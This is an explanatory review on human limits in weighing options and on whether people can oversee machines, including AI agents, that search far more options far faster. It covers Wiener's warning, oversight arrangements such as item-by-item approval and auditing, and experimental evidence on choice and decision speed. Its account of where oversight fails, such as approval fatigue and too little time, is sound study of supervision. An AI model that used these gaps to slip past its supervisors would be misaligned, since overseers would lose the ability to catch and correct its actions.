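# Human limits on considering options, and whether people can supervise machines that search far more of them

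## The question: slow choosers supervising fast searchers

In human oversight of automated systems, at least one person supervises a machine and usually has the authority to change what it does. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied on this arrangement for decades, and lawmakers now require it for many risky uses of artificial intelligence. Machines are often used because they can search far more possibilities than a person can, and far faster, yet a person must then judge whether the machine chose well. People tend to compare a handful of possibilities and take seconds to hours to choose one, while a machine may evaluate thousands or billions in the same time.

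When a driver types an address into a phone's route planner, the planner compares thousands of ways to get there and displays one. Each route is an *option*, a course of action or an answer that somebody could choose. *Search* is generating options and evaluating them in order to pick one. The displayed route is the *proposal*, the option that the machine puts forward or acts on after its search. The driver is the *supervisor*, the person who is responsible for checking the machine's proposals or actions and who can stop or change them. If the car drove itself but waited at every junction for the driver to press "accept", that would be *item-by-item review*, in which a person approves or rejects each proposal before it takes effect.

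Even a small town holds a surprising number of options. On a square grid of streets, ten blocks by ten, there are 184,756 equally short routes from one corner to the opposite corner, before anyone counts detours. A driver who gave each of them a single second would need a little over two days without sleep. (Real planners don't list them all either. They discard most of them in bulk, but they do it in a moment.)

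### Three different tasks

The driver's job sounds like one job, but there are three tasks inside it.

One is judging the proposal, which here means checking whether the route reaches the right address and whether the bridge on it is open. The driver can do this by studying that single route, whether the planner compared ten others or ten million.

It is harder to tell whether the search passed over something better or safer, because the driver needs to know about routes that never appeared on the screen. A good route may still be worse than one the planner never generated, or one it ranked low because it doesn't measure what makes that route better. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for Fortune magazine, Burck (1964) reported an early warning of this kind from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. They feared that a computer plotting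 a new highway from physical factors alone might overlook the importance of putting the road where it won't create ugliness. Searching more routes wouldn't help, because the computer would still judge each one only on physical factors.

Whether a person can keep up with a machine's proposals depends mostly on how many there are and how long each takes to judge. Suppose a dispatcher oversees 300 vans, and each van gets a new route every ten minutes. That is 1,800 proposals an hour, or one every two seconds. If each route takes a minute to judge, the dispatcher can review only 60 an hour, however good their judgement is.

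Evidence about one task often doesn't apply to another. Experiments that plant a bad recommendation and count how many people reject it measure how well people judge proposals. Checking every step of a mathematical proof by computer shows that the proof is correct, but not whether a shorter one exists. Game engines, which search faster than any player, are more useful for studying what people overlook, since a strong engine can identify the move that nobody considered. Logs from coding tools and driverless fleets mainly provide evidence about volume.

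### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The classic statement of the worry comes from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for the journal Science, Wiener (1960) argued that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but that this understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to prevent anything. He compared this to a driver who senses the danger but hits the wall before his foot reaches the brake. Wiener was responding to the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His argument requires only that the machine be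 faster than its supervisor, even if it is no cleverer.

Wiener's main example was machine checkers, which IBM had developed furthest. A learning program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as mobility or pieces won and lost. From time to time it reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit what had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought this kind of learning left designers and operators unable to follow many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions, so they had trouble foreseeing side effects in time to intervene.

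On Wiener's view, a stop button wouldn't be enough, because a supervisor also needs timely information. He compared a supervisor without it to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because the brain gets no information about the body's position. The sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and can't stop it, might have drowned if he'd had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library. Wiener's other example is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory is fast by the standards of a computer, but the owner is still ruined because the news reaches him too late.

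Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. He had already raised this concern in a 1949 draft for The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter Pessimists Archive, where he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the checkers program, replied in Science that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces nothing that people haven't put into it. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

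Burck set out Samuel's fuller case four years later. The program consistently beat Samuel, but it used no information or technique that a person couldn't know. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. A game of checkers holds about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, so the program looked ahead selectively instead of examining them all. It also remembered past positions and improved its scoring by routines that Samuel had written. Samuel inferred that people would need to understand more and more to build better machines, and would therefore stay on top. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of people. He guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night.

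This is a strong answer to fears of rebellious machines, and Wiener probably agreed with more of it than the exchange suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and complained about people so bamboozled by the word "machine" that they don't see what machines can and can't do.

Samuel's reply is weaker as an answer to the argument about time. He explains that the program won because it did in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. That is close to Wiener's premise, since a person could check the analysis but would finish long after the game was over. Samuel's better point is that the programmer does their thinking before the machine starts, when nobody has to keep up with it. This is reassuring only to the extent that the programmer wrote the machine's behaviour. *AI Agents Push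 Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a very different kind of program. Today's AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one, and they run on language models with abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" given the good that computers had done. Twenty years without a catastrophe do count against Wiener's gloomier predictions. But by Samuel's own description, computers had mostly been storing and processing information, work that usually leaves a person time to look at the result. Johnson and Kobler had instead worried about military computers that react so fast that the people nominally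 deciding have no time to decide. Burck's objection that such warnings came from supposition and not from experience was fair in 1964, but there is a good deal of experience now.

### Four places to stand

A supervisor can stand in four places relative to a machine's search. They differ a lot in who waits for whom.

In item-by-item review, the machine acts on a proposal only after a person approves it. The person could in principle stop every bad proposal, but the machine is slowed to a human pace. Many people already use AI agents this way, with the agent pausing to ask permission before it continues. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that tends to follow, in which people keep approving proposals but stop paying close attention to them.

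The supervisor can instead let the machine run, watch it, and interrupt it if needed. Nobody has to wait, and the supervisor has the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm to step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from an interdisciplinary seminar, that people are badly suited to long stretches of passive watching because they struggle to stay vigilant.

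A person can instead set rules beforehand, when there is plenty of time to think, such as that no van may cross the weak bridge or pass the school at three o'clock. Unlike approval, a rule can apply to every option in the planner's search, including the ones no person will ever see. But the person has to foresee what the rules must cover. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, because developers build agents to be flexible, and they conclude that people have to supervise an agent while it runs. Gaube and colleagues write that real-time supervision may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before anyone deploys them. If both groups are right, neither advance rules nor real-time supervision may be enough for these systems.

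Finally, a person can supervise after the machine has acted, as an auditor. The dispatcher looks for patterns in last month's routes. Wiener's bottle manufacturer was in effect an auditor too, but he checked too rarely. An audit can't undo a crash, but it can reveal problems that no single case would show, such as a system treating one group worse than another over thousands of decisions.

One person may well hold several of these positions. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides an AI system's mistaken reading of one patient's scan and also reports the pattern of errors to colleagues, who can restrict the system's use or have its makers retrain it.

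### What effective supervision takes

Putting a person in any of these places doesn't make them effective there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and gives four conditions for a person to do that reliably. It counts a supervisor as effective if and only if all four hold.

The supervisor needs causal power, which is the power to change the outcome. A supervisor with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does one whose workplace routinely ignores their objections. The supervisor also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.

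Then the supervisor must be able to act on those facts. Sterz and colleagues call this self-control, the ability to decide on any of the available courses and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep lacks it. So does someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, such as minding a fleet of driverless vehicles on an uneventful day. A supervisor who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker, still counts as in control. Lastly, the supervisor needs suitable motives, or fitting intentions. A personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the unfairness of a hiring system may find that the two duties conflict.

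Apart from the motives, this is a fairly standard account of moral responsibility. A supervisor who lacks power or knowledge is therefore ineffective and, on this account, not responsible for the result. People seem to feel something similar. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how supervisors see their role, not about how many crashes they would prevent.

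Gaube and colleagues build on the same conditions, turning them into questions about a working process. They ask whether the right information is available, whether the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly, whether the supervisor is able to intervene, and whether any intervention would work in the circumstances. They assess effectiveness by how much the frequency and severity of harm fall. Measuring outcomes is a useful check on any definition, because a supervisor can appear well equipped while accidents continue.

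Both accounts treat time as one factor among many. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure last of sixteen example factors that help or hinder a supervisor. They note that a few seconds' warning may be too little to understand the situation, and that a supervisor with only a split second to override may not manage to press the button. Gaube and colleagues place available time among the organisational factors, along with resources and clear responsibilities.

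When the machine is a fast searcher, there is a good case for adding time as a fifth condition: the supervisor must be able to finish judging while the outcome can still be changed. A well-run office can repair the button, train the staff and let them sleep, but no amount of training would let anyone judge 1,800 routes an hour. Improving one of the other conditions can even make the shortage of time worse, because an explanation attached to every proposal gives the supervisor better access to the facts but also more to read.

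Sterz and colleagues mention two design choices that would give the supervisor more time. The supervisor could slow the system's output, but that gives up part of the machine's appeal. Or a software tool could pick out the outputs that need human review, so that far fewer reach the supervisor, but someone then has to check whether the tool is picking the right ones.

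## How many options people consider: experiments and field studies

To tell whether a machine's search passed over a better option, a supervisor has to think of alternatives and compare them. Psychologists and economists have counted how many options people compare in laboratories, in shops, on sports fields and at fires, and the count is usually small. The reason matters as much as the count. If people stop at four options because they can't hold a fifth in mind, more time won't help much. But if they stop because a fifth is seldom worth the effort, they should consider more when comparing options takes less effort or the stakes rise.

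### Working memory

Working memory holds information while a person is using it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four, arguing that people reach seven partly by rehearsing and grouping the items. Each item is a chunk, meaning anything a person remembers as a single unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to most American adults but three to a child.

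Memory limits how many options a person can hold side by side. That number may well be below four, since a single option may take up several chunks, such as a route's toll, school and weak bridge. But a person can consider many more options by looking at them one at a time. A driver who compares each new route with the best so far needs to remember only two routes at once, or none if they write them down, so the total number they consider depends on when they stop looking.

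*Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) raises another doubt about the memory explanation. Even simple decisions involve dozens of brain areas and several billion neurons, so a capacity of only four would itself need explaining. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote suggest that people may look at few options because that is a good way to use limited time.

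### Consideration sets

A person's *consideration set* is the available options they actually compare. Drawing on five earlier studies, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote report that it usually contains around two to five options when people face many alternatives.

Eye tracking lets researchers directly count the options a person looks at. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues showed 41 hungry Caltech students pictures of 4, 9 or 16 familiar snacks at a time and gave them three seconds to choose one. The students had rated all 70 snacks beforehand. Each student made 75 choices and got to eat the snack from one of them, picked at random. Missing the deadline on that choice cost $3.

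| Snacks on screen | Snacks looked at, on average | Chose the best snack they had seen | Quality of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 71% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 58% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 50% |

Quality here is 0% for a snack of average value among those on the screen and 100% for the best one. When there were four times as many snacks, the students looked at only two more. They chose fairly well among the snacks they saw, but they often didn't see the best one. With 16 on the screen, they looked at it 43% of the time. Memory also affected their choices. They chose the best snack 83% of the time when it was the last one they had looked at, but only 38% of the time when they had seen it four looks earlier.

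Whether a student looked at a snack depended a lot on its position on the screen and little on its value. Students chose the middle snack of nine about 60% more often than average. Reutskaja and colleagues also sorted the displays by how well each student's favourites happened to line up with the places where that student tended to look. Choice quality was 91% in the best-aligned quarter and 30% in the worst. So whoever lays out the screen strongly influences what a hurried chooser overlooks, and a supervisor usually gets their list from the machine, in the machine's order.

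The students had only three seconds to choose, and choosing a snack is a minor decision. But they took about two seconds on average, even with 16 snacks on the screen, perhaps because they feared the $3 penalty.

### Stopping at good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people search until they find an option that meets some standard and then stop, rather than looking for the best one. This is known as *satisficing*. The standard is often called a reservation value, after the lowest price a seller will accept.

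It is hard to tell from final choices alone how many options people considered, because an observer can't distinguish the options they rejected from those they never looked at. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, describe a way around this problem that they devised with Daniel Martin. The options were sums of money written out as arithmetic, so that "seven plus three minus two" was worth $8. People saw 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations, and had two minutes to choose. They could change their selection at any time, and the computer paid them the value of whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option found so far selected, so the record of changes shows how their search progressed.

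People failed to choose the best option 44% of the time. The failure rate ranged from 11% when the options were ten easy sums to 81% when they were forty hard ones, where the average loss was more than $8. When people switched options, they almost always switched to a better one, so they mostly got the arithmetic right. They lost money because they stopped before reaching the best sum. A rule that people stop once they find a sum above a fixed value, estimated from the data for each condition, matched whether they continued or stopped in about 77% of cases.

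Stopping early can be rational if looking is hard work. Suppose a person holds an option worth *v* dollars and would give up *c* dollars to avoid working out one more sum. They should go on only while the expected improvement from another sum is larger than *c*. The values in this experiment followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so the expected improvement is 4*e*<sup>−*v*/4</sup> (ignoring the cap of $35). The person should therefore stop at about $8.30 if they would give up 50 cents to avoid another sum, and at about $5.50 if harder sums raise that to a dollar. People's stopping values did fall when the sums got harder, as this reasoning implies.

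But that calculation does not include the number of options, and people's stopping values rose with the size of the set. Caplin and Dean leave this unexplained. People with forty options earned more than people with ten but fell further short of the best option available.

In a version with no time limit and an ordinary payment for the final choice, 22 people still missed the best option 38% of the time, and 65% of the time when the options were forty hard sums. Giving supervisors more time may therefore not stop them from overlooking things, since these people could have taken longer and chose not to.

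The snack study fits satisficing less well. Reutskaja and colleagues looked for a sharp threshold and didn't find one. A student was more likely to stop after seeing a better snack, but the chance rose gradually and never passed 50%, even for snacks the student loved. A mixed model, in which the chance of stopping rises both with time and with the value of the best snack so far, fit better. The experiments probably differ because snacks take less effort to evaluate. A glance at a chocolate bar takes about a third of a second, so there is little reason to stop at the first good one, while seven additions and subtractions take much more work.

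### Coming up with options

In all these experiments, participants chose from a list they were given. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that most research on decisions works this way, although in most of life people have to think of the options themselves, which is called *option generation*. For example, a traveller who has just missed a train has to think of ways to spend the next hour, and may think of visiting a museum that turns out to be closed but never think of the one that is open.

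The best-known finding about option generation comes from handball. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed that experienced people under time pressure do well to act on the first good idea that comes to mind. They reasoned that experience links situations to the actions that have worked in them, so the most strongly associated action comes to mind first and weaker ones follow. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) recounts that the players' later ideas did tend to be worse than their earlier ones. Players who came up with more options also made poorer choices and changed their minds more.

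Studies of other sports have found the same pattern. In *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues followed 73 children aged 6 to 13 and found that they thought of only a few moves in a football task, with the better ones first. Tennis players in a study by Murphy et al. (2019) usually chose the first option they thought of. Experts produced more relevant options and fewer irrelevant ones than novices.

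The rule seems to hold only for people with real expertise. An earlier study of 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters, found that move quality fell from the first idea to the third. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 92 weaker club players, who came up with 2.2 moves on average. Their first idea was not reliably better than their later ones. The stronger players in this group tended to come up with more moves, although the researchers had expected fewer.

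Fire commanders are the classic case outside sport. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently, and asked how the officer had chosen. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for it.

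Most of the officers' skill therefore went into working out what the fire was doing. One officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire, in the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was oddly hot and quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, and the fire turned out to have been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

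The 12% figure should be treated with some caution. The officers seldom felt they had made a decision, so the interviewers had to press them for alternatives and sometimes suggested some themselves. The officers gave their accounts from memory, in a few cases more than five years after the fire, and nobody formally measured whether different coders would have classified the accounts the same way. The study also wasn't designed to judge whether the officers' decisions were right. It is good evidence that experienced people act without comparing options, but much weaker evidence that their decisions are no worse for it.

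There is also evidence that people lose quite a lot by overlooking options. In several experiments that Del Missier and colleagues review, people had to think of ways to fix a university's parking problem, house a friend with no money or use a piece of land. They usually came up with something decent but left out many of the most valuable possibilities, even when researchers gave them ample time or paid them for more or better ideas. Expert mechanics diagnosing faulty cars overlooked possibilities too. This failure differs from stopping early in a list of sums, because someone who has thought of four solutions to a parking problem gets no signal that a fifth exists.

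Del Missier and colleagues suspected that both camps were right about different things, and tested this with 141 students. The students had six minutes per problem to list as many solutions as they could to three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. Students who listed more solutions had a better best solution, but the average quality of their solutions was lower. Adding an idea to a list can't make the best one worse, but if people's good ideas tend to come first, each addition lowers the average.

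Which effect matters depends on how much time people have to evaluate their options. A handball player must choose almost immediately from whatever comes to mind, so extra weak ideas add chances to choose badly. A long list does little harm to a city planner, who has months to sort the good ideas from the bad. A supervisor who must tell whether a machine missed something better also benefits from a long list, even when time is short, because a quick, sound first idea is little evidence of what else was possible.

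### Breadth and depth

A person with a complete list of options still has to decide how to divide their attention among them, which is called the *breadth-depth* problem. For example, someone with an hour to choose a plumber can call many plumbers briefly or a few at length.

Suppose, for example, that a buyer can choose among many apricot suppliers. Each has an unknown share of good apricots, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The buyer has 100 coins, and each coin buys one apricot to test. After testing *n* apricots from a supplier and finding *g* of them good, the buyer should expect a share (*g* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of the rest to be good. If the buyer tests one apricot from each of 100 suppliers, about half the suppliers will pass, and the buyer can't tell those suppliers apart. Picking any one of them gives an expected share of 2/3, or 67%, and testing more suppliers this way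 wouldn't raise it. If the buyer instead tests 50 apricots from each of two suppliers, they will know both very well but can expect only about 66% from the better one. Testing ten apricots from each of ten suppliers gives about 87%, which is close to the best that any even split can do.

*Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022) tested a theory in which, above a certain budget, the best number of suppliers to look at grows roughly with the square root of the budget. A buyer with 100 coins should look at about ten suppliers, and a buyer with four times as many coins should look at only twice as many suppliers. A buyer with only a handful of coins should spend each one on a different supplier. The buyer should also look at more suppliers when most of them are bad.

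Time, unlike coins, can be divided as finely as one likes. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote worked out the best policy for a chooser who splits a fixed total time *T* among *M* options, and whose impression of each gets less noisy the longer they look. Everything turns on one number, the capacity *C* = σ<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>*T*/σ<sup>2</sup>, where σ<sub>0</sub> measures how much the options differ in value and σ how noisy the impressions are. If values follow a normal distribution with mean μ<sub>0</sub>, the chooser can expect to get

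μ<sub>0</sub> + σ<sub>0</sub> *E*<sub>*M*</sub> / √(1 + *M*/*C*)

where *E*<sub>*M*</sub> is the average size of the largest of *M* random draws from a standard normal distribution. Adding options raises *E*<sub>*M*</sub>, because the best of many tends to be better than the best of a few. It also raises the divisor, because each option gets less time and the chooser is more likely to mistake a poor one for the best.

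When capacity is small, the gain over choosing blindly is proportional to *E*<sub>*M*</sub>/√*M*, which is 0.40 for two options, 0.49 for three, 0.515 for four, 0.520 for five, 0.517 for six and 0.49 for ten. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote show that this small-capacity peak is at five whatever the distribution of values. Five is also at the top of the range that people tend to consider. But a chooser who looks at three options, or at ten, still gets about 94% of the gain from looking at five, so the theory gives a good reason to consider a handful of options but hardly any reason to prefer a particular number within that range.

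Vidal and colleagues ran the apricot example as an experiment. People saw a wheel of 10 or 32 suppliers on a touch screen and received between 2 and 32 coins to spend on sample apricots. They had to spend all the coins before learning which samples were good. They then bought 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had sampled. On average, 25%, 50% or 75% of apricots were good, depending on the block. The experiment had four versions, with 18 or 45 people in each.

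With two or three coins, people sampled almost as many suppliers as they had coins. At the largest budgets, they sampled only about 0.4 times as many suppliers as they had coins. The theory predicted an abrupt switch between the two policies, but people switched gradually. The number of suppliers they sampled was close to the number of coins raised to a fixed exponent (a power law).

| Average share of good apricots | Best exponent | People's exponent |
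|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| 75% | 0.612 | 0.688 |

People's exponents are all close to 3/4, which means that doubling the budget raises the number of suppliers by about 68%. This is consistent with the square root rule, an exponent of 1/2, because that rule applies only to large budgets. The experiment also included small budgets, for which one coin per supplier is right, so the best exponents over its range are well above 1/2 too.

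People consistently sampled too few suppliers when good apricots were rare and too many when they were common, as if they didn't quite believe how bad or good the market was. In both cases they moved closer to the best policy in the second half of a block. They also spread their coins too evenly among the suppliers they had picked. Vidal and colleagues report that the best uneven splits would have made only a small difference to the outcome, which fits the flat curve in the other model.

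A follow-up, *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (Vidal, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), tested how people divide their effort across a series of choices. Forty people each had a single budget of 20 to 80 coins for 10 or 20 purchases in a row, with 20 suppliers each time. They could also buy without sampling any suppliers. The best strategy is to spend the same amount on every purchase when many suppliers are good, but to concentrate the coins on some purchases and choose at random for the rest when few are.

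People adjusted their spending to the market and the budget, but they varied it more than was best. They saved coins for later and reacted to how the last purchase had gone. This again hurt their results only modestly. Vidal and colleagues suggest that the extra variation may serve other purposes, such as gathering information and avoiding the risk of a blind purchase. A supervisor with a queue of proposals and one working day faces much the same problem, except that a proposal approved without inspection may do more harm than a bad purchase.

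### Choice overload

People who consider only a few options might be better off seeing only a few. The idea that a long list does harm, known as *choice overload*, became famous largely through a study that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery shop with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who came to the smaller one. In a second experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 30 liked it less than people who chose from 6.

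Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, gathered every experiment of this kind they could find, published or not. The 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, gave 63 comparisons between a small set (7 options on average) and a large one (34 on average). The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), with positive numbers indicating overload. An attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket, with 504 participants, found no harm from the larger display.

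A mean of zero can hide real effects in both directions, and the results did vary more than chance would explain. Most of this excess variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and six lowest results, while the mean hardly changed. Published papers reported more overload than unpublished ones, and early papers more than later ones, as one would expect if surprising results are easier to publish when they are new. The clearest pattern was that people who knew the subject, or already knew what they liked, did better with more options.

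So a long list doesn't reliably put people off choosing or leave them less happy with their choice. Most of these experiments measured satisfaction or whether people chose at all, and people can be satisfied without having found the best item. The experiment with sums measured whether they found it, and their losses grew as the list got longer.

### Limits, policies and expertise

None of these studies found a maximum number of options that people can consider. The firm limits are on how quickly a person can take in each option and how many they can keep in mind at once. Students shortened each look from 373 to 310 milliseconds when they faced 16 snacks instead of 4, and they could hardly go any faster. People can consider well over four options when a screen saves them from having to remember each one. In the supplier task, where the wheel displayed every result, people with 32 coins sampled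 about a dozen suppliers.

The small consideration set looks more like a policy than a fixed capacity, because it grows when people have more to spend and when good options are rare, and people settle for less when each option takes more work. Whether the policy is sensible depends on who bears the consequences of missing a better option. A shopper who stops early saves effort and only ends up with the second-best snack, but when a supervisor stops early, the harm may fall on someone they are supposed to protect, such as a patient or a pedestrian.

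The policy explanation also doesn't cover options that people never think of, because nobody can decide that an option isn't worth examining without having thought of it. Money and time did little to help the people with the parking problem. A machine's long list could help a great deal with such missed options, provided that the machine ranks options by something the supervisor cares about.

Expertise mainly changes which options people think of first. It makes their first idea more reliable and helps them notice when a situation is no longer typical. There is little evidence that it makes them search widely, and in the research that Del Missier and colleagues review, experts mostly did not think of more options than non-experts. Expertise also helps less when the situation is new. Eight of the 18 decisions in which the fire officers compared options came from one fire at an oil pumping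 station, which took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything they had seen. They deliberated in groups and eventually brought in consultants.

Better tools and higher stakes could therefore increase the number of options people consider, but probably not by much. If the 3/4 exponent held for far more samples than anyone has tested, a person would need 10,000 samples to look at 1,000 suppliers. Under the square-root rule, they would need a million.

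## How fast people decide, read and judge

The number of options a person can consider in a day depends on how long each one takes. A practised driver brakes at a red light in about a second, while a referee may spend an hour on one page of a mathematical proof. Psychologists have measured the quickest choices most precisely, and those measurements can lead readers to greatly overestimate how fast a person can supervise.

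### Choosing among practised responses

In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman timed people as they responded to signals. Hick used between two and ten lamps that flashed in random order, each with its own key. People took longer when there were more lamps, but each added lamp made less difference than the one before. The *Hick-Hyman law* describes this as

*T* = *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1)

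where *T* is the reaction time and *n* is the number of equally likely responses. The constant *a* covers whatever doesn't depend on that number, such as seeing the lamp and moving a finger. The constant *b* is the time per *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Three practised responses give log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits, and seven give log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. At 0.15 seconds per bit, a common textbook figure, going from three responses to seven adds 0.15 seconds, and so does going from seven to fifteen.

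The time per bit depends a lot on how naturally the responses fit the signals. In a pilot experiment for *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, six people aged 25 to 30 needed 31 milliseconds per bit to press the button that a light indicated, and 68 to press the one opposite. Practice matters too, though researchers disagree about how much. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites findings that the number of choices doesn't affect how fast well-trained people respond, but *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites two experiments in which it still had a sizeable effect after 5,000 and 15,000 trials.

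For a million options, the formula gives about 3 seconds plus *a*. But looking at each one for a third of a second, about as long as the hungry students looked at each snack, would take a person almost four days without sleep.

The formula fails here because in Hick's experiment the lamp tells people which key is right. They already know all the keys and only have to find the one that matches. This is a bit like looking up a word in a dictionary, where a glance at one page rules out everything before it or everything after it. A million unfamiliar routes have no such order. Someone who learns that one route crosses a closed bridge learns little about the next, so the time needed to check them grows in proportion to their number. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* notes that, depending on the task, processing can stay constant as options are added or grow logarithmically, linearly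 or even exponentially.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) stretches the law by citing it as evidence that the human labour in a classification task is proportional to the uncertainty the worker removes, measured in bits. More uncertain cases do tend to take longer, but the time per bit more than doubled when people just had to press the opposite button, so bits don't convert to working hours at a fixed rate. Approving or rejecting a contract also removes at most one bit of uncertainty, however long the contract takes to read.

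Designers of menus and screens also cite the law. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, advise them to study visual search and decision making instead. Liu and colleagues also point out that the law even counts against the popular advice to show people fewer options at a time. If the 1 is left out of the formula, as it often is, choosing from one menu of 64 items takes 6 bits. Choosing from two successive menus of eight also takes 6 bits, but it is slower because the user spends the fixed time *a* twice.

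### Waiting for enough evidence

*Evidence-accumulation models* describe a decision as collecting noisy clues until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate.

Suppose a supervisor is judging whether a proposal is safe, and each clue points to the right answer 60% of the time. They decide as soon as one answer is ahead by *k* clues. Each additional clue in the lead multiplies the odds of being right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the share of wrong decisions is 1/(1 + 1.5<sup>*k*</sup>).

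| Lead required | Clues examined, on average | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 19 | 12% |
| 10 | 48 | 1.7% |

Once errors are rare, raising the threshold by one takes about five more clues and cuts the odds of error by a third. This works only if the clues are independent. A supervisor whose clues all come from the same inaccurate display can still be wrong, however long they wait.

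These models can also explain why people slow down when they have more options. Each extra option is another wrong answer that might reach the threshold by chance, so keeping the same error rate requires more evidence. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* calculates that the information required grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, as in the Hick-Hyman law. In the simulations of *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, both constants in the law changed with how heavily time was penalized relative to errors, which suggests that people's decision speed depends partly on how much they mind being wrong.

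The models mostly describe choices that take a second or so, but professionals also trade accuracy for speed in tasks that take minutes. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists reported on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. Together, they missed something major in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. This was a small pilot study, and one of the five did no worse at the faster speed.

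### When one sample is enough

Deciding quickly can be the best policy even if it often leads to mistakes. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many samples a person should take before each decision if every sample takes time. A sample is one guess at the answer, drawn at random according to the person's beliefs, so someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right will draw it 70% of the time. They found that, under reasonable assumptions about how long samples take, a person can earn the most over many decisions by taking very few samples for each, often just one.

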